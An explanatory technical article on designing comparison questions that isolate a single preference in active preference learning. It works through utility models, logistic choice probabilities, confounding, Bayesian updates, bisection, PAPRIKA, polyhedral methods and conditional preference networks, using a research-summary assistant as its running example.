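# Designing Questions That Isolate One Preference in Active Preference Learning

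## What an isolating question is and how answers become estimates

In active preference learning, a computer system chooses which options to show a person and learns what the person wants from their choices. For example, a delivery robot might show two routes, or a chatbot might show two answers to the same request. This kind of question is called a comparison. Because the person picks one of two options, the answer carries at most one bit of information, and what the system can learn from it depends on how the options differ. An isolating question is a comparison whose answer depends on one chosen preference, called the target preference, and as little as possible on anything else.

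Survey researchers' usual reason for not asking people directly how much each feature of a product matters to them, according to Orme's *A short history of conjoint analysis*, is that people can judge whole products but cannot reliably report how they weight the separate features. Roboticists turned to comparisons because people often cannot steer a robot well enough to demonstrate what they want. Bıyık's *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a Stanford thesis on robots that learn from comparisons, treats demonstrations as a broad but imprecise first picture of what the person wants, then adds comparisons because they "isolate specific, ambiguous aspects" of it. Some comparisons isolate these aspects better than others, and a badly designed one hardly does so at all.

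### Attributes, weights and utility

Suppose an assistant writes research summaries for one user. The summaries differ in reading time, whether they list their sources, and whether the wording is plain. Each of these is an attribute, meaning a property on which options can differ (roboticists call it a feature). The user has a weight for each attribute, which is how much their liking changes per unit of it: −0.25 for every minute of reading time, +1.25 for listed sources and +0.5 for plain wording. The assistant does not know these weights and has to estimate them.

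The usual model adds the attributes up, each multiplied by its weight. The total is the option's utility:

U = −0.25 × minutes + 1.25 × sources + 0.5 × plain wording

Sources and plain wording count as 1 when present and 0 when absent. Summary A takes six minutes, lists its sources and uses plain wording, so its utility is −1.5 + 1.25 + 0.5 = 0.25. Summary B takes ten minutes, lists no sources and also uses plain wording, so its utility is −2.5 + 0 + 0.5 = −2.

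Only the difference between the two utilities, here 2.25, affects the choice. As SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, the manual for a statistics program, points out, adding the same constant to every option's utility changes no choice. A shorter way to calculate the difference is to subtract B's attributes from A's first, which gives the difference vector (−4, +1, 0). A is four minutes shorter and adds sources, with the wording unchanged. Multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the results gives 1 + 1.25 + 0 = 2.25.

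The zero in the third place makes isolation possible. Both summaries are plain, so the weight on plain wording drops out of the sum and the answer carries no information about it. When an attribute has the same level in both options, survey designers call it overlap. A comparison with overlap on every attribute but one is a one-attribute contrast, and the gap depends on only one weight.

All this assumes that utilities add. Orme lists additivity among the "heroic assumptions" of traditional survey practice, but says the method tends to work well anyway. The assumption fails if, for example, this user cares about sources in a long summary but hardly at all in a short one. Keeping an attribute the same on both sides does not cancel such a dependence between attributes.

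### From utility to a choice

People do not always pick the option with the higher utility. They misread, hesitate or change their minds, and the closer the two options are, the more often it happens. A choice model turns the gap in utility into a probability. The standard one for pairs is the logistic or Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(user picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap / s))

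Here, s is the noise scale, which is 1 for this user. A gap of zero gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.731, and the gap of 2.25 between summaries A and B gives 0.905.

Choice consistency is the opposite of noise. Many papers write the formula by multiplying the gap by a consistency number instead of dividing it by a noise scale. Bıyık calls this number the rationality coefficient. According to *Multinomial logit*, lecture slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory, every option becomes equally likely as consistency falls to zero, and the better option is always chosen as consistency grows without limit.

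According to the slides, choices alone also cannot reveal the scale. Doubling all three weights and the noise scale leaves every probability unchanged, so choices cannot distinguish a user with strong preferences and erratic answers from one with mild preferences and steady answers. The slides and the running example fix the scale at 1. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025), a study of delivery robots that learn which routes a customer prefers, instead caps the length of the weight vector at 1. Ratios between weights do not depend on the scale, so listed sources are worth five minutes of reading to this user (1.25 / 0.25) whichever scale is used.

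The same model applies to language models. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) had a tutoring chatbot show two answers in different teaching styles and record which one a simulated student chose. They note that under these assumptions each comparison is one observation in a logistic regression, the textbook method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with the difference vector as its input. What the system can learn depends on which attributes the designer lists. Their list has one entry for each of six teaching styles and one for how well a style suits the question, so a choice between the rigorous prover and the Socratic guide gives the system information about each style as a whole. The two styles also differ in length and tone, but neither attribute has its own entry, so the system can't attribute a choice to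 either one.

### Why a confounded comparison fails

The user picks summary A over summary B with probability 0.905, so the assistant will very probably see that choice. The user may have picked A because they like sources or because they like short summaries. The choice does not show which attribute mattered, because the two changed together. Attributes that change together are called confounded attributes.

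More answers to the same question do not separate the two effects, because the probability depends only on their sum, and many users with different preferences share that sum. Each row below shows a possible user, with the probabilities of picking the summary that is shorter, has sources, or both.

| Weight per minute | Weight for sources | Shorter and with sources | Only 4 minutes shorter | Only with sources |
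|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | +1.25 | 0.905 | 0.731 | 0.777 |
| −0.50 | +0.25 | 0.905 | 0.881 | 0.562 |
| 0 | +2.25 | 0.905 | 0.500 | 0.905 |
| −0.75 | −0.75 | 0.905 | 0.953 | 0.321 |

The first row shows the user from the running example. The last row shows a user who dislikes source lists but accepts them to save four minutes. An assistant that asked only the confounded question could never tell these four users apart, no matter how many times it asked. The two one-attribute contrasts separate them because the answer probability for each contrast depends on only one weight.

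The Stanford textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* treats a noise-free answer as an inequality that cuts the space of possible weights in two and keeps one half. Picking A over B keeps every user for whom the combined value of saving four minutes and having sources is positive, including some who hate sources. The sources contrast makes the cut exactly between users who like sources and those who do not. Noise in the answers makes this boundary less sharp but does not change its orientation.

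Confounding is normal in ordinary data. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chose Brown University over Penn State. People would guess that the student wanted small classes, not a university that comes earlier in the alphabet, but the standard model treats every recorded difference as an equally plausible cause. The paper represents each option by 4,096 numbers from a language model, so a single choice has thousands of candidate explanations. After the choice is made, a language model proposes ten or fifteen dimensions that people in that domain plausibly care about, and the estimate concentrates on those. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, this predicted unseen choices better than restricting the estimate to random dimensions did. The method reduces the number of candidate explanations,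 but two plausible attributes that always change together remain as hard to separate as before.

Survey designers have an older remedy. They vary many attributes at once but choose the set of questions so that no two attributes are correlated across it. *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis* (Green, Krieger and Wind, 2001) describes a credit-card study with 12 attributes and 186,624 possible cards, in which 64 well-chosen cards were enough to estimate the separate effect of every attribute. The method again requires that attributes do not depend on each other, a condition stated explicitly in *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument*, which used it to cut 1,024 possible descriptions of a person's life to 16. A further drawback is that an assistant with one user has far less data to work with. Each person in the credit-card study saw only eight of the 64 cards, and the analysis also drew on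 people's direct ratings of the attributes. When one user answers only five questions, the meaning of each individual answer matters more.

### One update by hand

To turn answers into estimates, the system keeps a probability for each candidate set of weights and updates it after every answer. The probabilities before an answer are called the prior, and those after it are called the posterior. The system computes the posterior with Bayes' rule, multiplying each prior probability by the probability that a person with those weights would have given the observed answer, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

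Suppose the assistant considers only two values for the reading-time weight, 0 and −0.25, and two for the sources weight, 0.25 and 1.25. That makes four possible users, each with a prior of 0.25. Plain wording is the same in both options of every question, so it doesn't affect the choice.

Suppose the assistant asks the sources contrast, and the user picks the summary with sources. The probability of this choice is 0.777 for a person whose sources weight is 1.25 and 0.562 for a person whose weight is 0.25. Multiplying each user's prior probability by the probability of the choice gives 0.25 × 0.777 = 0.194 for each of the two users with the higher weight and 0.25 × 0.562 = 0.141 for each of the other two. The four products add up to 0.670, and dividing by that total gives updated probabilities of 0.290 and 0.210. The table compares this with the result if the assistant had asked the confounded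 question first and the user had picked the shorter summary with sources.

| Weight per minute | Weight for sources | Prior | Posterior after the sources contrast | Posterior after the confounded question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.210 | 0.186 |
| −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.210 | 0.257 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.290 | 0.257 |
| −0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.290 | 0.299 |

After the contrast, the probability that the sources weight is the high one rises from 0.5 to 0.580, while the probability that reading time matters stays at exactly 0.5. After the confounded question, both probabilities rise from 0.5 to 0.557, and the two middle users are tied at 0.257. One cares about time and only slightly about sources, and the other cares about sources but not at all about time. The two have the same probability of giving each answer to the confounded question, so repeating it cannot break the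 tie.

A single answer changes the estimate very little. Starting from even odds, the user would have to pick the sourced summary ten times in a row before the assistant could be more than 95% sure of the higher weight. A surprising answer changes it more. If the user had picked the summary without sources, the probability of the higher weight would have dropped from 0.5 to 0.337.

The posterior then becomes the prior for the next question. In Bıyık's formulation, this step assumes that each answer depends only on the current question and the person's weights, not on earlier answers. Suppose the assistant asks the confounded question first and then the sources contrast, and the user again picks the sourced summary. The probability of the higher sources weight rises from 0.557 to 0.635. The probability that reading time matters falls from 0.557 to 0.553, even though both options in the second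 question had the same reading time, because sources now account for more of the first choice. A question that isolates one preference can therefore also help interpret the answer to an earlier confounded question.

Real systems have too many possible weights for a table, so Tung and colleagues draw a large sample of plausible weight lists and use the sample to represent the posterior. As before, they choose a comparison, record the answer, update the posterior, and repeat, stopping after a fixed number of rounds. Choosing each question based on earlier answers is called adaptive questioning.

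### Where the method came from

Most of these ideas are older than the systems that now use them. Conjoint analysis, the survey method behind the credit-card study, grew out of a 1964 paper on measurement by the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey. Green and colleagues date the first article on it in a marketing journal to 1971. Around the same time, the market researcher Rich Johnson, whose client wanted to weigh 28 product features against each other, began asking people about two attributes at a time. According to Orme, respondents struggled with the many tables this produced, and in 1985 Johnson's company, Sawtooth Software, released a program that chose which trade-offs to show each person during the interview. It showed pairs of partial descriptions, usually with two or three attributes each, and varied them according to earlier answers, which is already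 close to asking an isolating question.

Serious work on adaptive comparisons in robotics began with *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017). The system generated pairs of driving manoeuvres and asked which one the person preferred, choosing each pair to rule out as much of the space of possible weights as it could. In a driving simulation, it approached the correct weights faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not generate their own manoeuvres. The aim was to learn all the weights quickly, and a question that varies several attributes at once can serve that aim well, so the questions did not need to isolate a single preference.

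*On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) traces this line of work from Bradley and Terry's scores, through models that explain the scores by attributes, to reward models. Developers fit reward models to human comparisons and use them to train language models to be aligned.

### The designer's decisions

A designer who wants to isolate one preference has eight decisions to make, roughly in this order.

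1. Name the target preference and pick a form of comparison that can reveal it. A one-attribute contrast suits a single weight. A ratio of weights calls for a trade-off question, in which one option is better on one attribute and the other on a second.
2. Set the level of every attribute that stays constant, in case the target depends on it.
3. Score the candidate questions, usually by information gain, the expected drop in the system's uncertainty.
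4. Find out which preference is still unsettled, and direct the score at that one.
5. Decide how many attributes should differ within one question.
6. Make two options that differ there and nowhere else, which is hard when the options are texts or robot movements.
7. Put the question in words that do not bring in a preference of their own.
8. Check the estimate against new choices, and decide when to stop asking.

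## What comparisons in one or two attributes reveal

The designer first decides which preference to target and which form of comparison can reveal it. For the research-summary assistant, the target might be whether the user likes source lists, how strongly, or how much extra reading they would accept to get them. Each target needs a different form of question.

### One attribute: sign and size

Suppose the two summaries in a one-attribute contrast differ by an amount d, and the user's weight for that attribute is w. The choice model then becomes

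P(user picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w × d / s))

The only facts about the user in this formula are the weight w and the noise scale s. A user who never makes errors picks A whenever w × d is positive and B whenever it is negative. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose well for a large group after asking each person very little. In its basic model, too, an answer depends only on the sign of the weights multiplied by the difference vector. Making the difference larger does not change the sign. A user who prefers a six-minute summary to a ten-minute one also prefers it to a sixty-minute one, so the assistant learns that the weight on minutes is negative but not how negative. One error-free answer reveals the sign, and further contrasts on the same attribute add nothing.

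The size of a weight can be inferred only from how often a person makes mistakes. The user in the running example picks the summary with sources with probability 0.777 when everything else is the same. An assistant that knew this probability could calculate the weight divided by the noise scale, which is the natural logarithm of 0.777 / 0.223, or 1.25. For a four-minute difference in reading time, the probability is 0.731 and the logarithm is 1, or 0.25 per minute.

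In practice the assistant has to estimate the probability from a limited number of answers, and a precise estimate takes many. After 20 independent answers to the sources contrast, a 95% confidence interval for the size runs from roughly 0.2 to 2.3. After 100 answers it still runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. Independent answers are also hard to get, because a person who sees the same two summaries again will remember what they chose.

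### When one option dominates

If the assistant already knows the sign, a one-attribute contrast mostly wastes a question. Nearly everyone prefers six minutes of reading to ten when the summaries are otherwise identical. The shorter summary dominates the longer one: it is better in one respect and worse in none. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) makes avoiding such pairs the first of its four rules for choosing survey questions, because picking the dominating option rules out no weights. A noisy user's answer still gives a little information about size, but only at the slow rate described above.

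It therefore makes sense to settle the signs before asking other questions. Toubia and colleagues did this when they surveyed 354 people about executive education programmes. They used warm-up questions to identify the version of each attribute that a person liked least, then asked the person to choose between whole programmes. In the summary example, the assistant can assume the sign for reading time, but not for sources, which some readers find distracting, or for plain wording, which a specialist might dislike.

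### Two attributes: the exchange rate

Suppose the assistant wants to know how many extra minutes the user would accept in return for sources. This exchange rate is the ratio of the two weights, which is 5 minutes for this user. Error-free answers to one-attribute contrasts reveal only the sign of each weight, so they cannot distinguish a rate of 5 from a rate of 50.

A trade-off question can help measure the exchange rate between sources and time, which is the number of extra minutes the user would accept to get sources. The assistant offers two summaries with the same style of wording, and the one with sources takes m minutes longer than the one without. The difference vector is (m, +1, 0), and the gap in utility is 1.25 − 0.25m. An error-free user picks the summary with sources when m is below 5 and the shorter summary when m is above 5. Each answer therefore shows whether the exchange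 rate is above or below m.

The remaining attribute, wording, has to stay constant. If the summary with sources were also the only one in plain wording, the gap would be 1.75 − 0.25m and the user would switch at 7 minutes. The assistant would then attribute all 7 minutes to the sources, when the user was giving up two of them for plain wording. Keeping the wording the same prevents this error, provided the user's exchange rate is the same for plain and technical summaries.

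When a user's answers are noisy, the assistant can also estimate the exchange rate from one-attribute contrasts. It estimates the size of each weight from that attribute's contrast and divides one by the other, which cancels the noise scale. This takes far more questions than asking about trade-offs directly. With 100 answers to the sources contrast and 100 to the four-minute contrast, the estimated rate has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of about 1.5 minutes. With 200 answers to trade-off questions, half at three extra minutes and half at seven, the standard error is about 0.6 minutes.

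### Finding the rate by bisection

A single trade-off question gives only an upper or a lower limit on the rate, so the assistant asks several and changes the number of minutes each time. Suppose it knows that the user likes sources and assumes that they would not read for more than 16 extra minutes to get them, so the rate is between 0 and 16. The assistant then uses bisection: it asks about the midpoint, keeps the half of the range that fits the answer, and repeats. In the table, the gap is the utility of the summary with sources minus the utility of the shorter one.

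| Extra minutes for sources | Gap in utility | Error-free choice | Range that remains | Chance that the noisy user picks the other option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.75 | Shorter summary | 0 to 8 | 32% |
| 4 | +0.25 | Summary with sources | 4 to 8 | 44% |
| 6 | −0.25 | Shorter summary | 4 to 6 | 44% |

Three error-free answers narrow the range from 16 minutes to 2, and its midpoint happens to be the true value. Each further answer halves the range, so five answers would narrow it to half a minute.

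The last column shows why this works less well with a real person. The running user answers the first question wrongly 32% of the time and the second 44% of the time, and has only about a 21% chance of answering all three correctly. Suppose they wrongly accept eight extra minutes in the first question. The assistant then puts the rate between 8 and 16. If the user correctly refuses 12 minutes and then 10, the range narrows to between 8 and 10. This excludes the true value of 5, and the assistant will never ask about that value again.

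Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, describe the same failure in surveys that adapt to each person. After one wrong answer, the estimate can get no closer to the true weights than the edge of the region that answer left. They assume a fixed chance of error and make the rejected region less probable instead of discarding it. If the bisection uses this method with a 32% error rate, a refusal of eight minutes leaves a probability of 0.68 that the rate is below 8 and 0.32 that it is above. If every rate from 0 to 16 was equally likely at the start, half the probability now lies below about 5.9 minutes, so the assistant would ask about that next instead of 4. It could still return to the upper range if later answers supported it.

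A fixed error rate is a simplification, since the running user makes more mistakes when the options are close. Toubia and colleagues found that the accuracy of their estimates hardly changed over a wide range of assumed error rates, even though their simulated people followed the logistic model. But no method of counting answers changes the fact that bisection moves towards the offers the user finds hardest to judge. To be 95% sure that the majority answer is correct, the assistant would need to repeat the eight-minute question about 20 times and the four-minute question about 170 times. A designer with a patient user and ten questions should expect a range several minutes wide.

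### PAPRIKA: two criteria at a time

PAPRIKA (Potentially All Pairwise RanKings of all possible Alternatives) is a decision-making method based on trade-off questions. Paul Hansen and Franz Ombler invented it at the University of Otago in New Zealand, and the company 1000minds has supplied software for it since 2003. Health services have used it to decide which patients should have surgery first.

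The software shows two imaginary options that differ in two attributes, each option better on one of them, and tells the person to assume that everything else is the same. The person picks one or says that they are equal. The software then skips any other comparisons that the answer has already decided.

In the running example, suppose a summary takes six or ten minutes, has sources or not, and is plain or technical. There are then eight possible summaries and 28 pairs. If the assistant knows all three signs, one summary dominates in 19 of the pairs. The other nine contain only six different trade-offs to ask about, because an attribute that is the same in both summaries doesn't affect the comparison.

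The assistant asks whether the user would rather have sources or save four minutes, and the user picks sources (1.25 against 1). It then asks whether they would rather save four minutes or have plain wording, and they pick saving four minutes (1 against 0.5). These answers imply that sources beat plain wording, that sources and plain wording together beat saving four minutes, and that sources and saving four minutes together beat plain wording. Two answers have therefore settled five of the six trade-offs. The sixth is between sources and the combination of saving four minutes and plain wording (1.25 against 1.5), and only a question with three differences can settle it. PAPRIKA can go on to such questions or stop after those with two differences, and then calculates weights that fit all the answers.

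The answers put the trade-offs in order, but many sets of weights can fit the same order. With only six and ten minutes to choose from, the assistant learns that sources are worth more than four minutes, but they could be worth five or fifty. More levels of reading time would narrow this down, as in the bisection, but would take more questions. The user in the running example gets the question about sources and four minutes wrong 44% of the time, and because the assistant infers other rankings from that answer, an error can reverse rankings the user never saw.

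### Cutting the set of possible weights

Polyhedral methods, which survey researchers developed in the early 2000s, estimate all the weights together. They treat each possible list of weights as a point in a space with one axis per attribute. Each error-free answer rules out the points on one side of a flat boundary, and the points that remain after several answers form a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces.

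The difference vector determines the angle of each cut. The eight-minute question separates people who would give up more than eight minutes for sources from people who would not. All the cuts pass through the point where every weight is zero, so they never reveal the absolute sizes of the weights. Researchers therefore fix the scale in advance, for example by making the weights add up to 100.

Toubia and colleagues look for a question that cuts the polyhedron through the middle, so that both answers are about equally likely, and across its longest direction, where the weights are least certain. With two options per question, their procedure works like this:

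1. The computer finds the centre of the polyhedron and its longest axis. An exact calculation would take too long with many attributes, so it uses an ellipsoid that approximates the shape.
2. It takes the two points where this axis meets the surface. Each point is a possible user, and the two users have very different weights.
3. For each of these possible users, it builds the option that they would like best, subject to a limit that makes both options about equally attractive to a user at the centre.
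4. It shows the two options, keeps the part of the polyhedron that fits the answer, and starts again.

These steps don't limit how many attributes can differ. Even an answer that cuts the polyhedron in half may reveal little about any one preference, because it constrains a combination of several weights.

The results depend heavily on how many mistakes respondents make. Toubia and colleagues gave 1,000 simulated respondents 16 questions each, with four options per question. When the respondents had similar tastes and made few mistakes, the average error in the weights was 0.418 with polyhedral questions and 0.692 with a fixed, balanced set of questions. When they made many mistakes, the fixed set did slightly better, with an error of 0.964 against 1.033.

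The version that allows for mistakes did better in simulations, and Toubia and colleagues also tested it in a survey of 2,255 wine drinkers in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Most of them answered ten questions from this version and ten from a fixed set tuned on a pilot survey. They then ranked six wines, and the researchers checked how well each set of answers predicted the ranking. The average correlation in Australia and New Zealand was 0.483 for this version and 0.449 for the fixed set, compared with 0.300 and 0.293 in the United States. The advantage is small, and too few people tried both this version and the original polyhedral method to show how much allowing for mistakes helped.

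### The coordinate-wise method

Polyhedral methods can also go a long time without narrowing the range for a particular weight. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, point out that these methods don't prevent successive cuts from being nearly parallel. Their example comes from a related problem, learning the shape of a person's utility curve for a single quantity. The first four cuts of an older polyhedral method were almost parallel, and the range for one of the unknowns didn't shrink at all. If that unknown had been the target preference, the person's first four answers would not have narrowed its range.

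Their alternative decides on the cuts first and then finds questions that produce them:

1. The computer starts with every list of weights that is still possible. The weights add up to 1, so with N attributes only N − 1 of them can vary freely.
2. It finds the smallest ball that contains all these lists. The centre of the ball, c, is its current estimate.
3. It picks N − 1 directions at right angles to each other. The first can follow the longest axis of an ellipsoid around the possible weights.
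4. For each direction α, it places a cut through the centre and calculates the difference vector that produces this cut. The entry for the last attribute is −(α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + …), with one term for each free weight. The entry for every other attribute i is the same number plus αᵢ.
5. It builds two options with these differences, records the person's choice and discards the weights that conflict with it.
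6. After N − 1 answers it fits a new ball and repeats the process until the ball is small enough.

Because the cuts are at right angles, each round shrinks the ball's radius to at most √(1 − 1/(N − 1)) of its previous value, where N is the number of attributes. With four attributes, a round of three answers reduces the radius by at least 18%. With ten attributes, a round of nine answers reduces it by at least 6%, and often by more.

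Wei and colleagues work through an example with three attributes and true weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. At the start, the only information is that no weight is negative, and the centre of the first ball is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The first direction is (−0.78, 0.62), which gives the difference vector (−0.7, 0.7, 0.08), almost a pure trade-off between the first two attributes. The second direction gives (−0.08, 0.08, −0.7), mostly a difference in the third attribute. After two answers the estimate is (0.05, 0.45, 0.50), still some way from the true weights.

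The example also shows that the method can come close to the simple forms of question. If the first direction were (−0.71, 0.71), the difference in the third attribute would be zero, and the question would be a pure trade-off. But the options in the question from the perpendicular direction would then differ only in the third attribute. Since no weight can be negative, one option would dominate, and we would learn nothing from the answer.

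Each "coordinate-wise" cut tests one weight, but the options can differ in more than one attribute. To test whether the first of three weights is above 0.3, the formula gives the difference vector (0.7, −0.3, −0.3). Every attribute changes because the weights are shares of a total, so comparing one share with a fixed number involves all the others. A designer who wants to isolate a preference has to decide whether the target is a share of the total or an exchange rate between two attributes, because options that test an exchange rate need to differ in only those two attributes.

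Adding the same amount to both options doesn't change the difference vector, so the designer has some freedom in choosing the options. Wei and colleagues recommend levels that are realistic and easy to compare. For example, they say that round numbers make the choice easier, while uneven ones may describe real products better.

In a test of the method, 100 simulated customers chose between wireless headsets that differed in price, battery life, comfort and noise cancellation. Each customer answered 30 questions, and the signs of the weights for price, battery life and comfort were unknown at the start. After two answers, the best estimate had all four signs right. After about ten, every list of weights that was still possible had the right signs, while the theoretical worst case was 39 questions. The ranges of possible weights also shrank more steadily than with the 2004 polyhedral method.

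These results come from simulated customers who never made mistakes and cared strongly about every attribute, which makes the signs of the weights easier to find. Under the same conditions, four one-attribute contrasts would have revealed all the signs with certainty. The longer procedure is worthwhile when the designer also wants the relative sizes of the weights.

### What "about equal" and "strongly prefer" add

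So far the user has had to pick one of the two summaries. If they may also answer "about equal", one answer can provide as much information as several choices. Suppose the assistant offers sources for five extra minutes and the user says that the two summaries are exactly equal. The gap 1.25 − 0.25m is then zero, so the exchange rate must be 5, whereas a choice would only have shown whether the rate was above or below 5.

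Toubia and colleagues describe the same difference for surveys in which people state how much more they like one option than the other. Each such answer gives an equation, which reduces the set of possible weights by one dimension, while a choice only removes part of the set. They also note that after enough of these equations, no weights satisfy them all, because people's judgements are not that exact.

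Reading "about equal" as a range is safer. Suppose the user in the running example says it whenever the gap is smaller than 0.25 in either direction. One minute is worth 0.25 to them, so "about equal" at six extra minutes means that the exchange rate is between 5 and 7. Definite answers also become more informative, since a definite refusal of eight minutes now means that the rate is at most 7, not just below 8. However, the assistant does not know how small a gap this user calls equal, so it has to estimate that as well. It should also first check that both attributes matter, because someone who cares about neither sources nor reading time would say "about equal" to every trade-off between them.

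In a one-attribute contrast, an answer of "about equal" shows that the attribute matters little or not at all, which a single forced choice cannot show. Such answers also help locate a threshold, the level at which a preference begins or changes. For example, another user might not mind how long a summary takes up to 10 minutes but dislike every minute after that. The assistant compares a 4-minute summary with longer ones that are otherwise identical. The user prefers 4 minutes to 16, calls 4 and 10 about equal, and prefers 4 to 13. The threshold is between 10 and 13 minutes, or somewhat lower if the user also ignores small differences. A single weight per minute cannot describe this user, so the assistant needs a separate weight for the minutes above the threshold.

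An answer of "strongly prefer" also gives information about the size of a preference. Suppose the user in the running example calls a preference strong when the gap in value is at least 1. They strongly prefer a summary with sources to one without (a gap of 1.25), but only mildly prefer to save three minutes (0.75). If they apply the same standard to both questions, sources must be worth more than three minutes to them. These two one-attribute comparisons therefore put a limit on the exchange rate between sources and time, which error-free choices alone could not do.

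Ge and colleagues prove that a researcher who asks each person for one plain comparison can find the group's average weights but not how much people differ. If half of a group likes sources as much as the other half dislikes them, every question splits the group in half. The same happens if the group is divided over plain wording instead, so the researcher cannot tell which attribute people disagree about. The researcher can recover the full spread of preferences by asking each person for two comparisons, or by asking one question about whether they strongly prefer an option. The proof assumes that the researcher can ask a very large number of people and vary the options in any direction, so it does not show that two answers are enough to learn one person's weights.

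The table matches each target to the form of question that reveals it.

| Target | Example | Form of question | What the answers reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of a weight | Does the user like sources? | One-attribute contrast | One error-free answer settles it; a noisy user needs several |
| Size of a weight | How strongly do they like sources? | The same contrast many times, or with "strongly prefer" as an answer | Size relative to the noise, or to the user's own idea of "strongly" |
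| Exchange rate | How many extra minutes would they accept for sources? | Trade-off questions with different numbers of minutes and everything else constant | An upper or lower limit from each choice; a narrow range from "about equal" |
| Threshold | From how many minutes does length start to matter? | One-attribute contrasts at different levels, with "about equal" as an answer | The levels between which the user stops answering "about equal" |

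## When the answer depends on what was held constant

In a one-attribute contrast about sources, the assistant still has to choose how long both summaries are and whether both use plain wording. These shared levels are the background of the question. If the user values sources the same amount in every background, the choice of background does not matter. Otherwise, the answer holds only for the kind of summary the user saw.

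### Preferential independence

Decision theorists call an attribute preferentially independent of the others when a person ranks its levels in the same order whatever the levels of the other attributes. Someone who says "all else equal, I prefer summaries with sources" is claiming this about sources. Taken literally, the claim covers every pair of summaries that differ only in sources, whether both are short, long, plain or technical, but a single comparison confirms it for only one pair.

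Another user reads short summaries for the gist and checks sources only in long ones. Short summaries take 6 minutes and long ones take 12. Each minute lowers this user's utility by 0.25, as in the running example, but sources add 1.25 to the utility of a long summary and nothing to that of a short one. The table shows the utilities when the wording is technical throughout.

| | No sources | With sources | Value of sources |
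|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Long summary | −3 | −1.75 | 1.25 |
| Cost of six extra minutes | 1.5 | 0.25 | |

Statisticians call this dependence an interaction. The preference for sources is not preferentially independent of length, because the user is indifferent to sources in one row and wants them in the other. Length is preferentially independent of sources, since the user prefers the short summary in both columns, but six extra minutes lower the summary's value by 1.5 without sources and by only 0.25 with them. The additive formula needs length to have a constant weight, which a constant order of preference does not guarantee.

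An assistant that asks about sources only in short summaries will see the user's choices split evenly and conclude that sources do not matter. It will then expect the user to pick a short summary without sources over a long one with sources 82% of the time, when the true figure is 56%. Asking about sources in both short and long summaries and pooling the answers is no better, because it gives a weight of about 0.57, which is wrong for both lengths.

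### Measuring the dependence

The assistant can measure the interaction by running the same contrast in two backgrounds and subtracting. If p is the probability that the user picks the summary with sources, then

interaction / s = ln(p_long / (1 − p_long)) − ln(p_short / (1 − p_short))

For this user, p is 0.777 in long summaries and 0.5 in short ones, so the interaction is 1.25 − 0 = 1.25. The formula assumes the noise scale s is the same in both backgrounds. A user who skims long summaries and makes more mistakes there would appear to care less about the sources in them. The assistant should mix the two contrasts within one sitting, because a user who changes their mind between sittings can produce the same pattern as an interaction.

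The interaction is a difference between two estimates, so it is less precise than either one. With 100 answers in each background, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.9. With 20 answers in each, the interval runs from about −0.1 to 2.6, so the assistant could not rule out that sources are worth the same in both backgrounds.

The number of backgrounds also grows quickly with the number of attributes. Suppose the summaries can differ in five attributes, each with two levels: length, sources, wording, whether they include a chart and whether they use bullet points. If sources are the target, the other four can be combined in 2⁴ = 16 ways, and each combination is a separate background. At 100 answers per background, checking this one preference in every background would take 1,600 answers. With ten attributes, there would be 512 backgrounds.

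### Conditional preference networks

Most preferences probably depend on only a few other attributes, so the assistant mainly needs to find out which ones. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a diagram of these dependences. It has a node for each attribute that matters, and an arrow from one attribute to another when the preferred level of the second depends on the first. Each node has a table with the preferred level for every combination of levels of its parents, which are the attributes with arrows pointing to it.

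*Learning Conditional Preference Networks* (Koriche and Zanuttini, 2010) uses the example of Susan, whose household robot picks her clothes for evening events. Susan always prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones. She prefers a red shirt if the jacket and trousers are the same colour and a white shirt if they are not. Her coat, hat and shoes do not matter to her. Her CP-net has two arrows, from the jacket and the trousers to the shirt, and six rules, four of them about the shirt.

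Each rule is an "all else equal" statement about two outfits that differ in one item. Computer scientists call this one-attribute contrast a swap. A CP-net records the direction of each preference but not its size. For the user who checks sources only in long summaries, the CP-net would have an arrow from length to sources. It would have no arrow back, because this user prefers short summaries with or without sources.

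Koriche and Zanuttini studied how many questions a system needs to find the correct net when it does not know the arrows in advance. They considered two types of question:

- In a membership query, the system chooses two options and asks whether the person prefers the first to the second.
- In an equivalence query, the system presents its whole net, and the person either confirms it or gives an example that it gets wrong.

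Few people could check a whole net by reading it. A system can get the same information by acting on its current net until the person makes a choice that contradicts it, as when Susan swaps the shirt the robot laid out.

Koriche and Zanuttini prove that these corrections alone are not enough, even if every correction is a swap. Their proof uses a preference that reverses only when several other attributes each have a particular level. With 1,024 attributes and ten parents, there are more than 10²³ possible sets of parents, and each correction may rule out only a tiny fraction of them, so no method can guarantee finding the net within a reasonable (polynomial) number of corrections. This is a worst case, and a real person's corrections may well be more informative.

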